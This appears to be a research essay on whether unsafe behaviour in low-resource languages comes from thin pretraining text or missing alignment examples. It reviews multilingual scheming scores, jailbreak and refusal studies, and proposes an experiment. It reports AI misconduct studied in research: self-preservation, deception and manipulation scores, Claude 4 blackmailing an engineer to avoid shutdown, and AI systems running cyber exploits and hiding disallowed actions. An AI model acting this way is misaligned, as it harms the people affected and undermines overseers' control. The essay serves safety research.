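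The study tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with Petri, an automated system for finding bad behaviour. An auditor model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) held long conversations with Qwen in simulated situations. A judge model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the transcripts and scored many kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10. Truong and colleagues translated the scenarios into each language and averaged the scores for the five behaviours they considered most typical of scheming.

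In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are averages of the published scores for each language. The last column is the smallest number of scenarios that fits those scores. For example, the self-preservation scores of 3.4 in Spanish, about 2.6 in Portuguese and 4.4 in Vietnamese are all multiples of one fifth, which suggests five scenarios.

| Behaviour | English and Chinese | Arabic, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese | Scenarios (inferred) |
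|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.75 | 2.57 | 18 |
| Self-preservation | 1.00 | 2.85 | 5 |
| Self-serving bias | 2.00 | 2.17 | 12 |
| Deception toward the user | 2.22 | 2.58 | 39 |
| Encouraging a user's delusions | 3.36 | 3.69 | 18 |
| **Average** | **2.07** | **2.77** | |
| **Average without self-preservation** | **2.33** | **2.75** | |

The average difference is 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Self-preservation accounts for 52% of it, and leaving that behaviour out cuts the difference from 34% to 18%. The self-preservation scores also don't fit the coverage explanation well, since Arabic had the lowest possible score, the same as English and Chinese. The average gives each behaviour equal weight, so a self-preservation scenario counts almost eight times as much as a deception scenario. If the inferred numbers are right, counting every scenario equally would give a difference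 of about 22%.

Truong and colleagues also dropped scenarios that received the minimum score of 1 in every language. Including them would have lowered both groups' averages and reduced the percentage difference between them.

A permutation test of whether the difference could be due to chance gave a two-sided p-value of 0.039. The test shuffles the scores between the two groups many times and counts how often a difference at least as large appears. It treated the 30 scores (five behaviours in six languages) as independent, but the five scores for Vietnamese share a model, language, translator and judge, so anything unusual about one of these could affect all five scores.

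Shuffling whole languages avoids this problem. There are only 15 ways to choose two languages out of six, and the real result is the most extreme of them, so its p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, the lowest this test can give. Without self-preservation, English and Chinese still have the lowest averages, but the two-sided p-value rises to 2/15, or 0.13, because separating Arabic and Vietnamese from the rest gives a larger difference.

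The language shares are also estimates. Alibaba has not published them for this model, so Truong and colleagues relied partly on reports about related Qwen models that process speech. They put the languages into two groups and counted Spanish and Portuguese as "medium- to low-resource", although both have a lot of text online. A comparison of two groups can't show that scheming "scales" with coverage, as the title says. The evidence would be stronger if scores also rose steadily from Spanish to the languages with less text, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how the four languages rank by share.

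The judge may also have scored the same behaviour differently in different languages. Truong and colleagues reviewed ten scores per language themselves and found them reasonable, but used no second judge. They had language teachers check ten translations, in Chinese and Spanish only. The auditor may also have pressed Qwen harder in some languages than in others. A model that knows less in a language may make more false statements by mistake, which a judge could score as deception.

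### What a stronger study would need

To study how coverage affects safety, researchers need to know how much text the corpus contains in each language, and developers of the leading models don't publish this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the data only as multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of other languages. Researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl instead, which *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) calls a coarse proxy. It would be better to test a model whose corpus is open. Truong and colleagues considered some models with published language shares but rejected them because the models could not handle Petri's long conversations. A test that used single requests would avoid that problem.

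A study of this question would need many more than six languages. With six, a correlation between coverage and safety has to be stronger than 0.81 to reach the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 0.36 for 30 languages, though related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese aren't fully independent evidence. The researchers would have to use equally direct requests in every language, including some originally written in that language, and collect several replies to each request. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, so a single reply could be misleading.

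Native speakers would need to count refusals, harmful replies, and irrelevant or incoherent replies separately, and check the work of at least two automatic judges. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that replies in lower-resource languages were both more harmful and less relevant.

Even a strong correlation from such a study would not establish the cause, because languages with little pretraining text usually also have few examples in alignment training.

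## Is the cause missing pretraining text or missing alignment examples?

Low-resource languages usually lack both pretraining text and alignment examples, so researchers don't yet know which gap does more to make models unsafe in those languages. Experiments that didn't compare languages show that both can matter. Adding documents about AI conduct to pretraining changed which actions models chose in moral dilemmas, while examples of refusals mostly changed whether models complied with harmful requests.

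### Three accounts and their predictions

One possible explanation is that the model saw too little pretraining text in the language. A model that has learned little Hausa may not recognise a harmful request in Hausa, and a few thousand examples of Hausa refusals won't make up for the missing text. If this explanation is right, failures should increase steadily as a language's pretraining text gets rarer, and extra alignment examples should help little.

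Another possible explanation is that alignment training covers less than pretraining did, so the model has abilities that alignment training doesn't reach. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization. Failures should then peak where the model is capable but has seen few alignment examples, since a model that barely knows a language can't give a useful harmful answer in it. The numbers below are invented.

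| Language | Requests the model understands | Refused, of those understood | Harmful answers, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much text, many alignment examples | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Some text, few alignment examples | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Very little text, few alignment examples | 20% | 30% | 14% |

The peak appears only when the researcher counts all requests. Among requests the model understood, the harmful share rises from 5% to 60% to 70%, which looks like an effect of thin pretraining.

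A skew towards English may also shape both the pretraining text and the alignment examples, because English dominates the web and developers write most alignment examples in English. Failure rates would then correlate with the amount of pretraining text in each language, even if missing alignment examples were the real cause and the text had no effect on safety. Comparing existing languages can't rule this out, so researchers have to change one dataset while keeping the other the same. The study of scheming in six languages didn't do this.

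### Alignment training in ten languages

*The Language Barrier* tested in 2024 whether alignment examples in a language make a model safer in that language. The researchers started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before any alignment training. They machine-translated English alignment data into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They fine-tuned the model on the example answers in all ten languages, then trained it further with a reward model, which scores replies. They also tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2, but Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered.

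GPT-4 sorted the replies to harmful requests into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. The harmful rates below leave out irrelevant replies.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Irrelevant, high-resource | Irrelevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 67.0% | 75.2% |
| Translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 62.2% | 71.8% |
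| Translated examples, then reward | 66.0% | 78.0% | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% |

The translated examples lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and about 10 in low-resource ones, although each language had the same examples. Training with the reward model undid part of the gain. The reward model picked the better of two replies 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance, compared with 63.3% in high-resource ones. When the researchers fine-tuned on one language at a time, examples in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and examples in a low-resource language helped in neither group.

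*The Language Barrier* concludes that the problem probably originates in pretraining. Before alignment training, harmful rates differed between languages by only 3 points, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that has not learned to refuse in any language can't have a gap in refusals between languages.

Poor translation could also explain why the examples helped so little. One small translation model produced the training data, translated the test requests and turned the replies back into English. If it garbled the Kamba examples, training on them would have helped little, however much Kamba the pretraining text contained. Poor translation could also have erased the differences between good and bad replies that the reward model needed to learn. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a later study on Hindi in which 40,000 carefully translated and filtered examples worked at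 least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

*The Language Barrier* includes one direct test of pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text, on the same translated examples. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both groups of languages, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. If a lack of pretraining text caused the gap, the extra text should have lowered the harmful rate more in the low-resource languages. But the extra text may have included too little of the five languages tested to show an effect.

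The ranking of the two groups also depends on the measure. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of relevant replies gives a rough estimate of the share of all replies that are harmful. For Meta's chat version, this estimate is about 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. The low-resource figure is lower because most of the replies in those languages were irrelevant.

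Newer methods that change only the alignment stage have had more success. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one that copied refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini into open multilingual models and made them more resistant to jailbreaks in both high- and low-resource languages. Another method edited a small set of weights, without further training, and reduced harmful replies in low-resource languages from models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A lack of pretraining text therefore can't be the whole cause, at least for the languages in those studies. The studies don't show how much safer the same models would have become with more pretraining text.

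### How models represent harmful requests

If safety training in English carries over to another language, the model should represent harmful requests similarly in both languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests and rewrote them to suit the local culture.

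For each model, the researchers took the internal vector at the last token of every prompt and calculated two differences:

r = average for harmful English prompts − average for safe English prompts

d = average for harmful prompts in the other language − average for safe prompts in that language

retained signal = (r · d) / (r · r)

The retained signal is 100% if d equals r. It is zero if the model separates harmful from safe prompts along an unrelated direction, however large the separation. A negative value means harmful prompts differ from safe ones in roughly the opposite direction to the one in English. The table gives the results for the corrected translations in a middle layer.

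| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. The culturally adapted requests gave similarly low values, so unfamiliar cultural references are unlikely to be the main reason for the weak signal.

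These results don't decline steadily as text gets rarer. Twi retained more than Hausa in all three models, although it probably has less text online. Swahili had the highest value in Llama and the lowest in Mistral. Mistral also complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, as one would expect if alignment training covered less than pretraining did. However, native speakers found many replies that repeated themselves, copied the prompt or contained corrupted Amharic script, which suggests the models handled these languages poorly in general.

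Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They did not alter the vectors to see whether the models would then refuse. The models' tokenizers also split Amharic into many small pieces, which may have distorted its vectors. A useful control would be a language with a moderate amount of text and its own safety training. If the English signal were strong in that language, the lack of alignment examples would be a more likely explanation for the weak signal in the four African languages. Oppong and colleagues say no open model of this size offers such a control.

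### Training that carried over to new situations

Alignment training can also fail to carry over to new situations within one language. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where they could act through software tools. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour, training on other tasks might have generalized badly, or safety training might not have covered these situations, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

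Kutasov and colleagues now think the misbehavior was largely due to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. If so, the pretraining corpus contained plenty of text in which AI systems behave badly, and had no coverage gap on this subject.

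The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasoning about values | 85 million | about 1% |
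| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples that closely matched the test helped only a little when they showed the right action without much reasoning. The advice examples worked as well as a matched set 28 times larger, even though they involved no tools and the person, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Answer quality was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%. Good examples of one situation can prevent failures in another, so a list of situations missing from the alignment examples would be a poor guide to failures.

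Training on the test situation can also hide a wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

Changing what the model had learned about AI conduct helped too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations made the model improve slightly faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools. These experiments show what repaired the failure, which is only indirect evidence of what caused it.

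Claude has also misbehaved outside fictional dilemmas. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, changed its priorities partly because of the need to anticipate how training will affect alignment. Anthropic can inspect both its pretraining corpus and its alignment examples, so an outsider who has to infer the gaps will probably find such failures even harder to predict.

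### Adding and removing text about AI conduct

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining corpora differed in what they contained about AI. One started from the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. For the filtered model, they removed most discussion of AI and text that described other intelligent non-human beings negatively. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the corpus, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

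Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. One set of questions came from articles and another from textbooks. The added documents covered only the situations in the article set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before alignment training.

| Pretraining corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
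| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training corpus left a coverage gap, but the model then chose fewer misaligned actions. Whether a gap makes a model less safe depends on what the missing text would have taught it.

The improvement on article questions is partly due to how closely the documents matched the test, since there were about 2,800 documents for each question. The textbook questions are better evidence of generalization, though the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind.

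All four models then received the same alignment training, with about 150,000 safety conversations. When a standing instruction told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Most of the safety conversations were about toxic content and users with harmful aims, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for a slight rise in misaligned choices by the model that had started out best. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs ended up safer than the unfiltered one, so the models that were worse after pretraining did not always stay worse after alignment training.

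Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also kept the alignment training the same. Between pretraining and alignment training, they trained models on documents about how an AI should behave. The models could then adopt different values, depending on the documents.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closest to varying the two causes separately. They inserted short first-person comments, in which an assistant judged the text by a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models with these comments throughout, only in the last stage, or not at all. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the same number of example conversations and varied the share about safety from 0 to 60%.

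In moral dilemmas, models that saw the comments throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 18 percentage points less often than models that never saw them. The share of safety examples made little difference there, but it did affect how often the models complied with jailbreaks. Compliance fell sharply once the researchers added some safety examples, then changed little above a share of about 5%.

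Minder and colleagues conclude that pretraining determines a model's values, but even their 0% setting contained alignment examples of a kind, because the AI model that wrote the answers to ordinary questions also followed the written values. When the researchers used the original answers from public datasets instead, the comments no longer gave an advantage in the dilemmas. So the effect of the pretraining text depended on later training that matched it.

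They also created small gaps in the alignment examples by removing every conversation that cited a particular rule. The models with comments in their pretraining text still cited the missing rules, while ordinary models never did. On average, they cited them at 21% of the usual rate. Pretraining text can therefore partly fill a gap in alignment examples, though citing a rule is easier than following it.

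Further training easily weakened the models' refusals. After the researchers trained the finished models further on chemistry material, one set of harmful requests succeeded 20 to 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Mixing in 5% safety examples kept the rate at about 2%. Lemofouet and colleagues report that fine-tuning safe models on a new language made them less safe even though the data was harmless. The chemistry result complicates that finding, because further training of any kind might have had the same effect.

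The two pretraining experiments gave different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only near the end of pretraining, while Minder and colleagues found that comments added late did not improve choices in the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much closer to their test, and that kind of material may be easier to teach late.

### Whether a measured gap predicted a failure

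None of these studies measured a coverage gap in a pretraining corpus and then correctly predicted where alignment would fail. Kutasov and colleagues identified the lack of tool use in Claude's safety training after the blackmail tests exposed the problem. A developer could have noticed this gap earlier by listing the kinds of situations in the alignment examples, but an outsider studying gaps in the pretraining corpus would have been looking at the wrong dataset.

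Tice and colleagues set out to test the prediction that negative text about AI makes models less aligned, which concerned what the corpus contained, not what it lacked. They proposed their explanation for the rise in misaligned choices after alignment training only once they had seen the result. Minder and colleagues knew in advance which rules their alignment examples lacked, but only because they had removed the examples covering those rules.

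### An experiment that varies both

To separate the two causes for a language, researchers could vary the amount of pretraining text and the number of alignment examples in that language independently. For Swahili, they could build three corpora of 500 billion tokens, with 50 million (0.01%), 500 million (0.1%) or 5 billion (1%) tokens in Swahili and the rest in English. The English text would cover the same mix of subjects each time. They would train a model on each corpus, then align separate copies of it with 0, 1,000 or 10,000 Swahili safety examples written by native speakers. English examples of the same requests would make up the difference, so the total stays constant.

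This gives nine finished models from three pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues report that each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so three would take about 60,000. Alignment training would add comparatively little. The researchers should repeat each pretraining run at least once with a different random starting point, because otherwise they couldn't tell an effect of the Swahili text from ordinary variation between runs. This would at least double the compute needed for pretraining.

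The table gives invented harmful rates, among replies that made sense, for the four extreme combinations.

| Swahili text | Swahili safety examples | If text matters most | If examples matter most | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Little | Many | 55% | 15% | 55% |
| Much | None | 15% | 60% | 55% |
| Much | Many | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column shows an interaction, in which the benefit of one change depends on the other. The examples lower the harmful rate by 5 points with little text and by 45 points with much text, so the interaction is 40 points. With 300 usable replies per model, chance differences between requests would give this estimate a standard error of up to about 6 points. The experiment could therefore easily detect an interaction of 40 points but could miss one of 10.

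If alignment examples matter most, the model trained on a lot of Swahili text but no Swahili safety examples should have the largest share of harmful answers among all its replies, because it can understand and answer more requests. Repeating the experiment in a second language, preferably one with a different script, would show whether the result is specific to Swahili.

The same design could test situations instead of languages. Researchers could vary how much pretraining text describes AI systems that use tools, and separately how many safety examples involve tools.

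The nine Swahili models could also show whether inferred gaps predict failures. Before anyone tests the models for safety, a separate team that doesn't know their Swahili shares would estimate those shares from each model's answers and token probabilities. The team would then use its estimates to forecast each model's harmful rate. The forecasts would be useful only if they were more accurate than a forecast that gives all nine models the same rate.
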